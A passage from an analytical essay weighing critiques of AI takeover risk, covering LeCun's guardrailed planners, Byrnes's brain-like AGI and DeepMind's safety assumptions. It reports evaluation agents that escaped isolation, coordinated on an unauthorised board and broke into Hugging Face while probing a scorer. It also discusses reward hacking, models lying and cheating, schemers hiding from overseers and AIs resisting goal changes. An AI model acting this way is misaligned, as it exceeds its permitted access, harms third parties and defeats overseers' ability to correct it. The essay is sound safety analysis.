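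Many people saw a higher figure for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%. The foundation measured it on the same day with a different harness, the software that shows the model its surroundings and passes on its moves. That harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Still, the gap between the two scores matters to a capability-level critic, because it shows that ordinary software around a network can make up for some of what the network lacks.

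These results are strong evidence against the claim that such models could not handle new problems or keep working for more than a few minutes. They also count against Rao's claim that internet training can't support effective action. He could reply that newer kinds of training have supplied the missing experience, but then his critique would no longer apply to the leading models.

Some narrower claims have not been refuted. Sutton complained to Sequoia Capital that a language model's weights never change while it is in use, and a model's success in an unfamiliar game doesn't show that it learned anything lasting. Constantin still bets that no drug will enter clinical trials without some kind of test-tube experiment before animal testing. She also says that a language model trained only on digital data will not invent molecular nanotechnology. METR's tasks and Chollet's games are not evidence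 for or against either of her claims. But a system could be dangerous without skipping experiments or inventing nanotechnology from digital data alone. It could, for instance, persuade or pay people to run the experiments.

### Testing doubts about goals

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being evaluated on their hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

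The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR had to infer this from what the agents wrote and did, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. But it is the best account available, and it can be read in two ways.

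On the more reassuring reading, the agents were pursuing a score people had assigned them, in a test that rewarded hacking. METR's account gives no sign that they wanted money, power or their own survival. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join in, so whatever drove the attack did not affect them all equally. On this reading, the incident is a serious failure of containment and test design, and a critic can still say language models have no goals of their own.

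The more worrying reading is that the agents chose their own means to an end. OpenAI assigned the test, but the agents came up with the message board and the break-in themselves. This is roughly what one would expect from the general risk argument, in which more resources help with almost any goal, although here the resources were only information and access. It is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's description of language models as systems without goals, because these agents acted on the world to bring something about. Sutton could reply that people supplied the goal here, as they do in mathematics, but his exception would then cover a real attack on another company.

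The incident does not show that the systems have goals of their own. Evidence of such goals would include agents that kept pursuing the same thing after the test ended, in unrelated tasks, or when it lowered their score. METR's account of the motive suggests the opposite, since an interest in the scorer makes sense only while there is a score to get.

Whether the system was pursuing an assigned goal or one of its own made no practical difference to Hugging Face, but it matters more for the risk of takeover. An assigned goal normally ends with the assignment, and developers can change the scoring, narrow the task or penalise break-ins. A system with a lasting goal of its own would have a reason to behave well during tests and to resist any change to that goal, which would make it much harder to catch.

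But the difference protects people less than it first seems to. Assignments can be long and ambitious, and somebody will eventually ask an AI to run a business for years or help win a war. A system pursuing such a goal too single-mindedly would have as much reason to gather resources and avoid interruption as one that had chosen the goal itself. A system that cares about the medical chart instead of the patient could also be dangerous, because it may have to get past security to edit the chart. In July, agents that were apparently interested in the scorer broke into another company.

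### Which critique lowers which risk

A simple calculation shows what each kind of critique does to the total:

takeover risk = C × G × F

misuse risk = C × M

C is the chance that a given method produces competent enough systems by some date. G is the chance that, if it does, those systems pursue goals that conflict with people's, and F is the chance that people then fail to stop them. M is the chance that somebody uses competent enough systems to cause a catastrophe, if the method produces them.

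Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 50%, G is 40%, F is 50% and M is 4%. Takeover risk is then 10% and misuse risk is 2%. A capability-level critique that cuts C to 10% reduces takeover risk to 2% and misuse risk to 0.4%. An agency-level critique that cuts G to 4% reduces takeover risk to 1% but leaves misuse risk at 2%, making misuse the larger risk. It might even raise M, since a tool with no goals of its own would have no objections that could lead it to refuse an order. Someone who accepts the agency-level critique should therefore worry less about what AI will do by itself and comparatively more about who controls it.

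Both reductions apply only to the method the critic has in mind. If Oak Lab or anyone else builds competent agents in another way, that method needs its own C and G. A critic who expects those agents to learn from rewards throughout their lives has no obvious reason to give that method a low G.

For language models, the evidence of 2026 makes a very low C hard to defend unless the critic can name an ability that they still lack and that a catastrophe would require. A low G is easier to defend, but the critic can no longer defend it by saying that language models merely predict text. The critic would have to argue that the goals people assign to them will stay too brief, or too easy to correct, to lead to a takeover. That may be true, but it depends on how developers train and supervise language models as well as on what a language model is.

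## Find out whether the critic's alternative would be safer

Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes both expect language models to stall before they become AGI, and by Byrnes's own account they share many assumptions about what will come afterwards. Yet LeCun isn't worried about extinction at all, while Byrnes puts the chance of doom at 90%, according to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. Their shared doubt about language models can't explain that gap, which comes from their forecasts of what will lead to AGI instead, when, and how safe it will be.

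### What the forecast has to contain

A successor forecast needs to answer six questions before it can tell anyone much about risk:

- What is the method? "A new architecture" could be almost anything, and without a method nobody can assess the rest.
- When would it arrive? The date determines how long people have to prepare.
- Where would the system's goals come from? Developers could write them down, train them in with rewards, or let the system pick them up from human data, and each of these can go wrong differently.
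- How far could people inspect its workings? Overseers who can read a plan before the system carries it out have a chance to stop it.
- How much computing would it need? Governments can find the owners of giant data centres, but not everyone with a good laptop.
- Who would build it? A design may be safe in its inventor's hands and dangerous in someone else's.

Many critics answer at most the first question, which leaves the conditional risk unchanged. LeCun answers most of the six, so his forecast is unusually easy to examine.

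### LeCun's forecast

LeCun criticizes generative models, which try to predict their data, such as words or video frames, in full detail. This works for text because the list of possible tokens is limited, but it works badly for video because most of the detail is unpredictable. If a ball might roll left or right, a network that has to predict every pixel will tend to average the two futures and produce a blur. In July 2026 LeCun dismissed the whole generative approach as unworkable for the real world, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

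LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It turns camera images into abstract descriptions and predicts the next description instead of the next image, so it can ignore unpredictable details. A JEPA is still a deep network, so a successful argument against deep learning as a whole would also apply to it.

LeCun (2026) also makes an argument about data in *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University. He estimates that a large language model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, and that a four-year-old has taken in a similar amount, about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, through sight. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about one byte per second. This comparison is a reason to train on video, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting system would be safe.

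LeCun expects superhuman AI, but not soon. He writes in his slides that there is "no question that machines will eventually surpass humans". But he said at Brown that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. He added that reaching it was almost certainly harder than people think, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He does expect a revolution sooner. In January 2026 he told a British parliamentary group that systems as general about the physical world as language models are about text would come over the next few years, as APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) records.

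In the same testimony, he called it "very dangerous" to assume that future AI will be a more powerful version of today's. So by his own account, the harmlessness of present chatbots is poor evidence that future systems will be safe.

LeCun is less specific about computing power, since his slides count bytes of data instead. One possible builder is his own company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. By June it had roughly a dozen people and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). But LeCun doesn't want a few companies to control the technology. He wants open platforms with weights that anybody can fine-tune, and he backs Project Tapestry, which would let countries and institutions train a shared model without handing over their data. If he succeeds, many people will be able to build on the technology.

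### How objective-driven AI works

LeCun's name for the full design is objective-driven AI, and in it people state the goal while the system searches for a way to reach it. A perception module first turns sensor data into a description of the current state of the world. A world model, which the system has learned mainly from video and other recordings, predicts the state that would follow from any action. A planner then tries out sequences of actions inside the world model and picks the one with the lowest task cost, a number that measures how far the predicted result falls short of the goal. Guardrails apply to the predicted states along the way, and they operate whenever the system acts, not only in training. For a longer job the system plans at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his New York office to Paris, where a higher level sets the subgoal of reaching the airport and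 a lower one works out how to get a taxi. In symbols, the planner looks for the actions that

minimise T(final state), subject to G(s) ≤ 0 for every predicted state s

where T is the task cost and G is above zero whenever a state breaks a guardrail.

### The safety argument

LeCun has claimed for years that this design would be safe. LeCun (2024), in slides for a talk at Harvard, called for systems that are "controllable & safe" and added "By design, not by fine-tuning". He repeated the phrase in Paris in February 2025 and remarked that language models rely on fine-tuning, according to the transcript in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. His April 2026 slides list the systems AMI Labs is working on as "controllable and safe". His reasoning seems to go like this:

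1. Developers can fine-tune a language model on only a tiny fraction of the prompts it might receive, so they can't guarantee its behaviour on the rest.
2. A planner with hard constraints cannot choose a forbidden action, whatever the request.
3. Objective-driven AI is therefore controllable in a way that language models are not.

The claim about fine-tuning is plausible, but if anything it is a reason to worry about language models. It doesn't show that a different kind of system would be safe, so all of the reassurance about LeCun's own systems comes from the claim about hard constraints.

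LeCun expects other machines to surpass people. If the constraints on those machines fail, he could be wrong about the danger even if he is completely right about language models.

LeCun sometimes mixes the two in public. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he responded to a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down AI development. He said that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, then presented JEPA as a better path, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). A listener could easily have been reassured by the weaknesses of a technology that LeCun hopes to replace.

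### Would the constraints hold?

The claim about hard constraints is mathematically true, because a planner that searches only permitted actions will never pick a forbidden one. It also holds in practice for some constraints. For example, an engineer can limit the force of a robot arm because a sensor measures force directly.

The constraints have to be hard, though, and LeCun's slides also include guardrail "costs". Suppose the planner minimizes the sum of the task cost and the guardrail cost. A plan that respects the guardrail but does the job badly might score 2 + 0 = 2, while one that breaks it and does the job perfectly scores 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. The planner would pick the second plan. Making the guardrail absolute easily fixes this, so the objection isn't deep.

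Byrnes made a deeper one in May 2023, in reply to LeCun's 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which the 2026 slides still cite as the long-term vision. In it, a fixed module gives the system something like innate drives, including hunger (a low battery), pain, curiosity and pleasure in human company. A second module, the critic, learns from experience to estimate future costs, so even in this design the system doesn't get all of its preferences from what people wrote down.

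In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity would all give the system reasons to escape human control. A machine driven to keep its battery full, for example, does better if it can recharge without asking anyone. He thinks removing those three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell would also give the system reasons to escape. LeCun's 2026 slides describe tasks and guardrails rather than hunger and pain, so the argument about drives is now less relevant. The rest of Byrnes's reply, about how to make a machine care about people, applies to guardrails almost unchanged.

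#### Guardrails need learned concepts

No sensor measures deception or injury to a person's interests, so developers would have to train a network to recognise them from examples. Byrnes imagines how this might work for the friendly drives in LeCun's paper. People rate video frames from 1 to 10 on whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Developers train a network on the ratings, freeze its weights and install it in the cost module. That network might rate highly a room of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, deliriously thanking the robot.

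The raters would never have seen a scene like that, because labelled examples cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. LeCun himself makes the same complaint about fine-tuning, which covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. His design moves this coverage problem from the system's behaviour to its guardrails. That may still be progress, since recognising harm could be easier than behaving well in general, but it does not guarantee safety.

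A commenter objected that the cost module would read the world model's internal concepts rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease one part of the problem. But people would then have to label concepts they can't easily interpret, and he didn't see how a fixed module could keep reading concepts that change as the world model learns. Another commenter suggested that the high-level concepts should hardly change over any five-year period, so people could keep up. This might work, but LeCun advertises systems that adapt quickly.

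#### A planner looks for the gaps

Ordinary software runs into a gap in its rules by accident. A planner compares huge numbers of options and picks the one that scores best, so it will tend to find any harmful plan that the guardrail wrongly permits. Suppose a guardrail catches 99.9% of harmful plans, and a thousand harmful plans would each do the job better than any safe one. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of those plans gets through is

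1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With ten thousand such plans, the chance is over 99.9%. Real errors would not be independent, and for many tasks no harmful plan beats the safe ones. But the calculation shows why a guardrail that looks excellent on randomly chosen plans might do badly against a good planner, and why improving the planner could make the system less safe.

Byrnes considers the obvious remedy of penalising any plan that looks unfamiliar. He thinks some version of this may be promising, but that the simple ones would stop the AI from learning new things or doing research, which is much of what people want it for.

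LeCun's own account of recent accidents fits this worry. He told Forlini that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and he blamed the leaky sandboxes that were supposed to contain them. But a planner that minimises a stated cost also does exactly what people asked, and someone has to design its guardrails without leaks too. LeCun could fairly reply that competent engineers would have built a better sandbox, but his argument about hard constraints was supposed to offer more than that.

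#### The world model can be wrong

A guardrail checks only the future that the world model predicts. If the model doesn't predict that an action will hurt someone, the planner can satisfy every constraint and still hurt them. JEPA's main strength is that it learns to ignore some details, but this may also cause trouble, because a guardrail can't react to a detail that the model ignores.

Predicting people is especially hard. V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun's colleagues published in 2025, set a record for anticipating what a person in a kitchen video would do next. It scored 39.7, which means roughly that the right action was among its five best guesses 40% of the time. Tech Times reported that, of two preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026, one gave a formal proof about JEPA and the other found current world models brittle. These are early systems and should improve, and LeCun is right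 that an agent with a decent world model has an advantage over one that can't foresee consequences at all. But a hard constraint can't reliably block harmful actions if the agent's predictions of their consequences are unreliable.

#### Other developers can leave the guardrails out

LeCun thinks AI is extremely unlikely to do major harm if people engineer it properly, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. That condition matters because a guardrail in a separate module is easy to inspect but also easy to delete. LeCun's 2022 paper makes the cost module immutable so that the AI's own learning can't change it, but an owner who has the code still could.

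Other groups are already releasing world models. In November 2026 a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which generates video predicting the results of an action. Agents can use it to plan. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that the release includes the weights and the full training code under an open-source licence. PAN 2 reconstructs video, so it doesn't use the architecture LeCun prefers, and nothing suggests that it is dangerous. But anyone can attach a planner to such a model, with or without guardrails.

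The policy LeCun favors would make this harder to prevent. He wants governments to regulate applications that affect people's lives, but not research and development. He has serious reasons: he fears that heavy regulation would entrench the biggest companies, and he regards their control over information as the biggest risk from AI. But rules on applications, which would cover a hospital or an airline, would do much less about someone who downloads a capable planner and secretly removes its constraints.

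### What would support the claim

Byrnes ended his post by urging LeCun to work on the problem, or at least to say whether he thought the work was worthwhile. LeCun's 2026 slides don't address the objection. They show the guardrails in the diagram and describe them as components that "implement safety constraints", but don't explain how to write a constraint for anything as vague as harm.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post by another writer from the same month as Byrnes's, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might answer the objections. This is encouraging for designs of this kind, but it suggests that the original needs changing.

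An experiment could make LeCun's claim much more convincing. Researchers would give a planner tasks that it could do best by breaking a rule that depends on a learned concept, such as a rule against misleading customers. They would test it in situations unlike those in its training, have people look for gaps in the guardrail, and have independent judges count the violations instead of relying on the guardrail to detect them. Then they would give the planner more computing power for its search. If violations stayed rare as its plans improved, that would be good evidence for LeCun's claim. If they became more common, Byrnes's worry about planners would look correct. Running a fine-tuned language model on the same tasks would show whether the new design is safer than the language model.

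The results LeCun presented in April 2026 concern whether such systems can plan, and his slides report no test of a guardrail. V-JEPA 2, for instance, learned to control robot arms from less than 62 hours of robot video, and it picked up and placed objects in two laboratories from which it had no data. This is impressive, but the researchers specified each goal with a picture of the desired result, and a picture can't specify that the goal be reached without misleading anyone.

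AMI Labs may have done such tests privately. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss its product plans. Until AMI Labs or someone else publishes such a test, "controllable and safe" describes what LeCun hopes to build. Someone who accepts everything he says about language models could reasonably lower their estimate of the conditional risk for his path a little, because its separate parts should be easier to inspect. His "zero concerns" would be justified only if the guardrails worked against a planner more capable than the people who wrote them.

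## Test the case where the alternative is harder to align

Byrnes expects the successor to language models to be far more dangerous than LeCun does. Someone who accepted Byrnes's whole view would have to raise their estimate of conditional risk, even if they also came to expect AGI later.

He gave his estimate of 90% in a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. He said it was the number he would pick if he had to, with all sorts of caveats. He has a hard time imagining things going well, but he admits that this is partly about him and not just the world. He gave no time horizon. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay from the same month (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he defines "P(doom)" as the probability of human extinction from AI if progress continues. By that definition, the 90% is close to a risk conditional on continued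 progress, not a forecast for any particular decade. He didn't calculate it, so its credibility depends on the argument behind it.

### What Byrnes expects instead

Byrnes calls the successor "brain-like AGI", by which he means an AI that uses the same algorithmic tricks that let people invent science and start companies, not a simulation of a brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he classes it as a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Like LeCun's design, it would plan inside a learned world model. It would also learn a value function, which estimates how good a plan is, and carry out the plans rated highly. Programmers would write a reward function, a piece of code that scores what actually happens, much as the brain makes pain bad and food good when a person is hungry. The system would keep learning its values from these rewards for as long as it ran, so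 *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) treats the design of the reward function as critical. Byrnes thinks the closest existing relative is MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned to play games by planning inside a model it had learned itself. He also expects the new method to go from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years, which would leave little time to study it.

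### From imitation to reward

Byrnes starts by asking why an AI that does something impressive chose that action. Random actions would almost never produce a proof or a successful company, so there must be an explanation. He thinks only two explanations work for very capable systems. Either the AI does what a skilled person would do in a similar situation, or it searches for actions that lead to a result it wants. He calls the second consequentialism.

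He argues that language models mostly do the first. Pre-training turns predictions directly into behaviour, because the token a network predicts is also the token it outputs. Nothing like this happens in a brain. A person listening to a sentence predicts sounds, but speaking requires commands to the larynx, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. People imitate each other only when something makes them want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, and lose interest if someone she despises does.

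A model that copies human behaviour also copies the habits and norms behind it. The kind words people write on the internet usually aren't the first step in a plot, so a language model's kind words probably aren't either. Byrnes therefore accepts Claude's apparent niceness as some evidence about current language models. He allows for exceptions, since models can respond to unusual prompts in very inhuman ways and much of their training text is fiction. Yudkowsky is less reassured and often compares a language model to an actress behind a mask. Byrnes thinks this comparison wrongly assumes that a model, like a person, first predicts what someone would say and then separately decides whether to say it.

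Brain-like AGI would not copy anyone in this direct way. Byrnes imagines watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. Understanding Ahmed's feelings doesn't change this. Hunters and soldiers, for example, use their understanding of others against them. Similarly, a system could learn everything about people by observing them and still not care about them.

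An AI without social instincts would also learn that people respond well to kindness. If cooperating served its interests in 95% of situations, it would cooperate in those, but it would have no reason to in the other 5%. An AI that cared about people and one that was waiting for an opportunity would behave the same way most of the time, so kindness would not be good evidence of good intentions. Byrnes thinks people find this hard to accept because nearly everyone they know has social instincts.

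It seems right that observing Ahmed wouldn't by itself make the system care about him, since facts about him don't create a wish to help him. But whether the system would be ruthless depends on what it learns from its rewards.

### Why rewards might not teach kindness

A reward function scores what its code specifies, which may not be what the programmers intended. One program learned to pause Tetris forever so it would never lose. Byrnes worries about subtler mistakes with more capable systems. If the programmers penalise the lies they detect, the system could learn either that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad, and he expects it to learn the second.

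The value function can also be wrong about the reward. The system usually corrects the error when it acts, receives its reward and updates. But if the error leads it to copy itself onto the internet or rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

Getting other AIs to supervise it might not solve the problem. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months building up a new company. A weaker AI that spot-checks 0.1% of the first AI's decisions can't judge any of them without knowing what the first AI has learned. But learning all of that may change the supervisor's own values.

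### The hard proof

Byrnes attributes 99% of a language model's competence to imitation. To explain the figure, he imagines asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof and uses what he calls "somewhat-made-up" probabilities for its chance of success before and after each stage. The gain from a stage, in orders of magnitude, is log₁₀(chance after ÷ chance before).

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Gain in orders of magnitude |
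|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pre-training | 0.1% | 47 |
| Training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 1 |
| Training on checkable answers | 30% | about 1.5 |

Pre-training supplies 47 of about 49.5 orders of magnitude, or 95%, a little below Byrnes's 99%. But the share depends heavily on the chance before training. If that chance were 10⁻²⁵⁰ instead, pre-training would supply 99%.

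If the real figures are anything like these, the later stages mostly make the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. A model with a 0.1% chance of success would need about a thousand attempts, on average, to find a correct proof. Byrnes told Shapira about a paper with a similar result, in which models trained on checkable answers rarely produced anything that the original model wouldn't produce within a thousand tries. Picking one option out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, whereas he thinks pre-training provides hundreds or thousands of bits. He isn't sure how far to trust research from outside the AI companies, because it may not use the latest methods. Developers have also been increasing training on checkable answers, so older results may understate its effect.

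The calculation doesn't show that 95% of the model's mathematical ability comes from imitation. An untrained network produces gibberish, so many of the 47 orders of magnitude must come from learning to write words and symbols at all. It also doesn't show that the later stages matter little in practice, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 1% of the time.

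It shows even less about motives. Suppose a pre-trained model cheats in one of every thousand attempts at a task, and that cheating works. Ten bits of selection would raise cheating to about half of all attempts. A small amount of reward training could therefore badly damage a model's character, even if nearly all its abilities came from imitation.

### Why more reward training could spoil language models too

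Byrnes illustrates this danger with three pie charts. Each divides a model's behaviour into behaviour that is nice and stays nice, is nice only until betrayal becomes advantageous, or is incoherent or grumpy. The charts are schematic, so the percentages below are invented.

Suppose that after pre-training, 40% of a model's behaviour is reliably nice, 2% is treacherous and 58% is incoherent. Training on feedback then rewards whatever looks nice. Treacherous behaviour looks nice until the betrayal, so the reliably nice and treacherous shares grow in proportion as the incoherent share shrinks, perhaps to 80% and 4%. The model seems much nicer, but the ratio of reliably nice to treacherous behaviour is still 20 to 1. Training on checkable answers rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects it to increase the treacherous share at the expense of the others. If that share rose to 20% and the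 reliably nice share fell to 70%, the ratio would be only 3.5 to 1.

He had fairly little evidence for the last step in 2025. He relied partly on his general argument and partly on heavy users' reports that the new "reasoning" models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. Some early training tasks had contained bugs that let a model succeed by cheating, and he expected developers to fix those. He thinks of the rest of the lying and cheating as a tradeoff in which developers gain competence but lose some niceness, and he doesn't know whether they can ever avoid that loss entirely.

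A commenter under *Foom & Doom 2* wrote that Anthropic had noticed Claude 3.7 exploiting loopholes to earn rewards, worked on the problem, and produced a Claude 4 that exploited them much less. Byrnes answered that ordinary methods can fix obvious cheating, and that he was worried about betrayals that developers would first see when it was already too late. By February 2026, he conceded that, for current models, companies had more or less worked out how to limit the damage from a small amount of reward training, but he thinks AGI would need much more of this training.

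To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new data from people. Humans developed language, science and industry without being given training data. To do the same, the models would have to keep changing their weights, with some test to determine which changes to keep. Without a good test, their mistakes would build up. If the test were whether an idea leads to good results, the models would be learning from consequences, and he expects this to gradually erase the niceness they got from people.

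A more hopeful commenter thought it more than 50% likely that training a model to keep a good character would prevent this. He suggested that developers continue that training throughout so that its influence never fades, and that the model could also judge new lessons by its existing values. This plan seems reasonable, and Byrnes's thought experiment doesn't rule it out, since nobody has to seal the box. But someone would have to show that the character training still works on a model that knows far more than its trainers.

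So Byrnes doesn't regard language models as a safe route to AGI. He doubts they can reach it, and thinks that if they did, it would probably be by losing the features that make them fairly safe now. They might also go on to invent brain-like AGI themselves.

### Humans learn from rewards and are often kind

Human brains also learn from rewards, by Byrnes's own account, yet most people aren't ruthless. He replies that evolution gave people social instincts, which make kindness and fitting in rewarding for their own sake. He guesses that these instincts would take only dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is researching what that code would be.

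This suggests that the problem is solvable, though Byrnes says only that a solution "probably exists". Human kindness may also depend on having a human body, a human community and years of growing up at human speed, and developers can't easily give an AI all of these.

A commenter on the 2026 essay made a stronger version of the objection. People evolved to seem like good allies, and the easiest way to seem like one was to become one, since pretending to care about your friends while exploiting them usually goes badly. Developers could apply the same pressure to AIs and could catch pretence more easily, because they can record everything an AI does, rerun situations and look inside the network. Byrnes replied that a clever schemer could copy any honest behaviour that worked, and would know what the overseers were looking for. If the overseers did find scheming inside the network, training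 against the signal might only teach the AI to hide it better, and starting again would probably produce the same result.

That last reply seems too quick, because a reliable way to detect scheming would at least give developers a strong reason not to release the system. But the commenter's proposal depends on the checks improving as fast as the AI does, and human evolution doesn't guarantee that they will.

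### Could developers learn the reward function instead?

Instead of writing the reward function by hand, developers could use the scores of a second network trained on examples, as they already do in training on human feedback. Byrnes objects that they use such scores gently, to adjust behaviour the model already has. They typically train the model to maximise something like

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ pre-trained model)

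where KL measures how far the new model's outputs have drifted from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, the model tends to find strange outputs that the second network wrongly scores highly.

In language models, those outputs are often harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" repeated. Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI wouldn't break down in the same harmless way. Reward training would have to build all of its abilities from nothing, he says, so a strong penalty for drifting would also stop it from becoming capable. If the training did work, errors in the learned reward would produce a capable agent with odd goals. His prediction is plausible, but it assumes an algorithm that turns poor rewards into good planning, and nobody has built one.

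Another commenter pointed out that judging is often easier than doing, and that the judge could be as intelligent as the system it judges. Spam filters, for example, work quite well. Byrnes replied that developers can't easily test whether an AI would escape if it had a real chance, because a clever AI might recognise a fake one. And a judge that planned and reasoned as well as the AI would also have to be trustworthy, so developers would face the original problem again.

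### There is no such system to test

One reader asked Byrnes why people should worry about a machine that AI safety researchers had made up. He referred the reader to an earlier explanation, which they didn't find helpful. He makes a better case in his essay, where he points to the game-playing agents and planners of the 2010s, which exploited any loophole they could find. Those are real examples of ruthless optimisation, but exploiting a loophole, such as pausing Tetris to avoid losing, doesn't involve scheming against anyone.

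The new system might also be less alien than Byrnes expects. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks developers would probably include a language model as one component and move gradually from the old method to the new one. The system would then start with some habits learned by imitating humans, whereas Byrnes forecasts a system that doesn't learn this way.

Asked what would change his mind, Byrnes named three results that would at least confuse him:

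- A company skips pre-training, trains a model entirely on checkable rewards, and gets one that isn't ruthless. He would definitely be confused.
- A company uses so much reward training that the model's written reasoning is no longer in any recognisable language, and the model still isn't ruthless. He would probably be confused.
- Reward training produces answers that the pre-trained model would almost never give (he suggests a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰), however cleverly researchers sampled from it. He might be confused.

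He noted that being confused is weaker than changing his mind, but the list still makes his view more testable than most forecasts about machines that don't exist yet. The last result would undermine his claim about where language models get their abilities, though by his argument, a model that got more of its abilities from rewards would also be more dangerous.

### Why Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

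Byrnes thinks alignment is very hard, but he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about making progress on it. He gives three reasons.

Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which shaped people's drives. Those drives then shaped what people want during their lives, so two steps separate evolution from the result. Byrnes expects programmers to write the AI's drives directly, which would leave only one step. Nobody yet knows what to write, but he thinks one step is probably easier to get right than two.

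He also thinks a superintelligence could care about more than the final outcome. If it only wants a certain person to end up with power, it might lock her up somewhere safe, take over the world and hand it to her later. If it wants her to keep her power the whole time, it has a reason to go on obeying her. Byrnes originally said that Yudkowsky expects AIs to care only about distant outcomes, but added a caveat after commenters objected that this misread Yudkowsky. The commenters also argued that such preferences might not survive when an AI designs its own successor, so the idea offers some hope but is not yet a plan.

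Byrnes also thinks more than one target is acceptable. For example, an AI that wanted to give people time to think and then follow their decision wouldn't need a perfect idea of the good future. An AI could also hand power to a person or institution, though this might lead to a permanent dictatorship.

### Friendly coding agents

In the February interview, Shapira said that using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had made him slightly more sympathetic to optimists. He had expected that even an AI asked to make coffee might try to optimise the whole universe, but the agent did hours of skilled work, then stopped and waited for its next instruction. Byrnes hadn't installed such an agent but believed the reports. He said that Claude's general niceness isn't evidence either way about more powerful future AI, because he expects that AI to work differently.

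Byrnes's answer follows from his forecast that language models will stall, so someone who is less sure of that forecast shouldn't simply adopt his answer. If they think there is a fair chance that AGI will descend from Claude, the obedience of agents is a reason to lower their estimate of the risk on that path, at least until reward training changes the agents much more. Byrnes himself isn't certain of his forecast, and he supports planning for the possibility that it's wrong.

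His rule also has to apply to bad behaviour. If Claude's good behaviour isn't evidence about brain-like AGI, then neither is the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out five months later.

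## Work out which alignment evidence still applies

Byrnes's rule is consistent, but too blunt for someone who is unsure what will replace language models. Some findings depend on a model learning from human writing, while others would probably hold for any system trained to get a high score. So it makes sense to ask what caused each experiment's result, and whether the system the critic expects to replace language models would share that cause.

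### DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind is unusually open about how much its safety planning depends on the technology staying the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI and lists five assumptions behind it. The first is that the "current paradigm" will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future.

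They define this paradigm by three ideas: developers use ever more computing power and data, systems turn these into abilities through learning and search, and better algorithms make the same resources go further. Language models fit the definition, but so do the programs that mastered Go by combining a deep network with a search through possible moves.

In the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan asked Albanie, who co-wrote the plan, what counts as the current paradigm. Albanie said the assumption would still hold if developers abandoned transformers. Evolutionary search, which improves a system by trial and selection and needs no gradients, would arguably fit too. Uploaded human brains would not fit, nor would logic-based expert systems built without learning or search. By this standard, LeCun, Sutton and probably even Byrnes expect the current paradigm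 to continue, since all three expect AGI to come from machines that learn.

Filan pointed out, and Albanie accepted, that a looser assumption is easier to believe but justifies fewer particular lines of research. This is a difficulty for the plan. For example, one of its proposals is to have AI systems explain their reasoning in a form that people approve of. That suits a language model, but it would be much harder with a planner that works with abstract descriptions of video, even though the planner also belongs to the "current paradigm".

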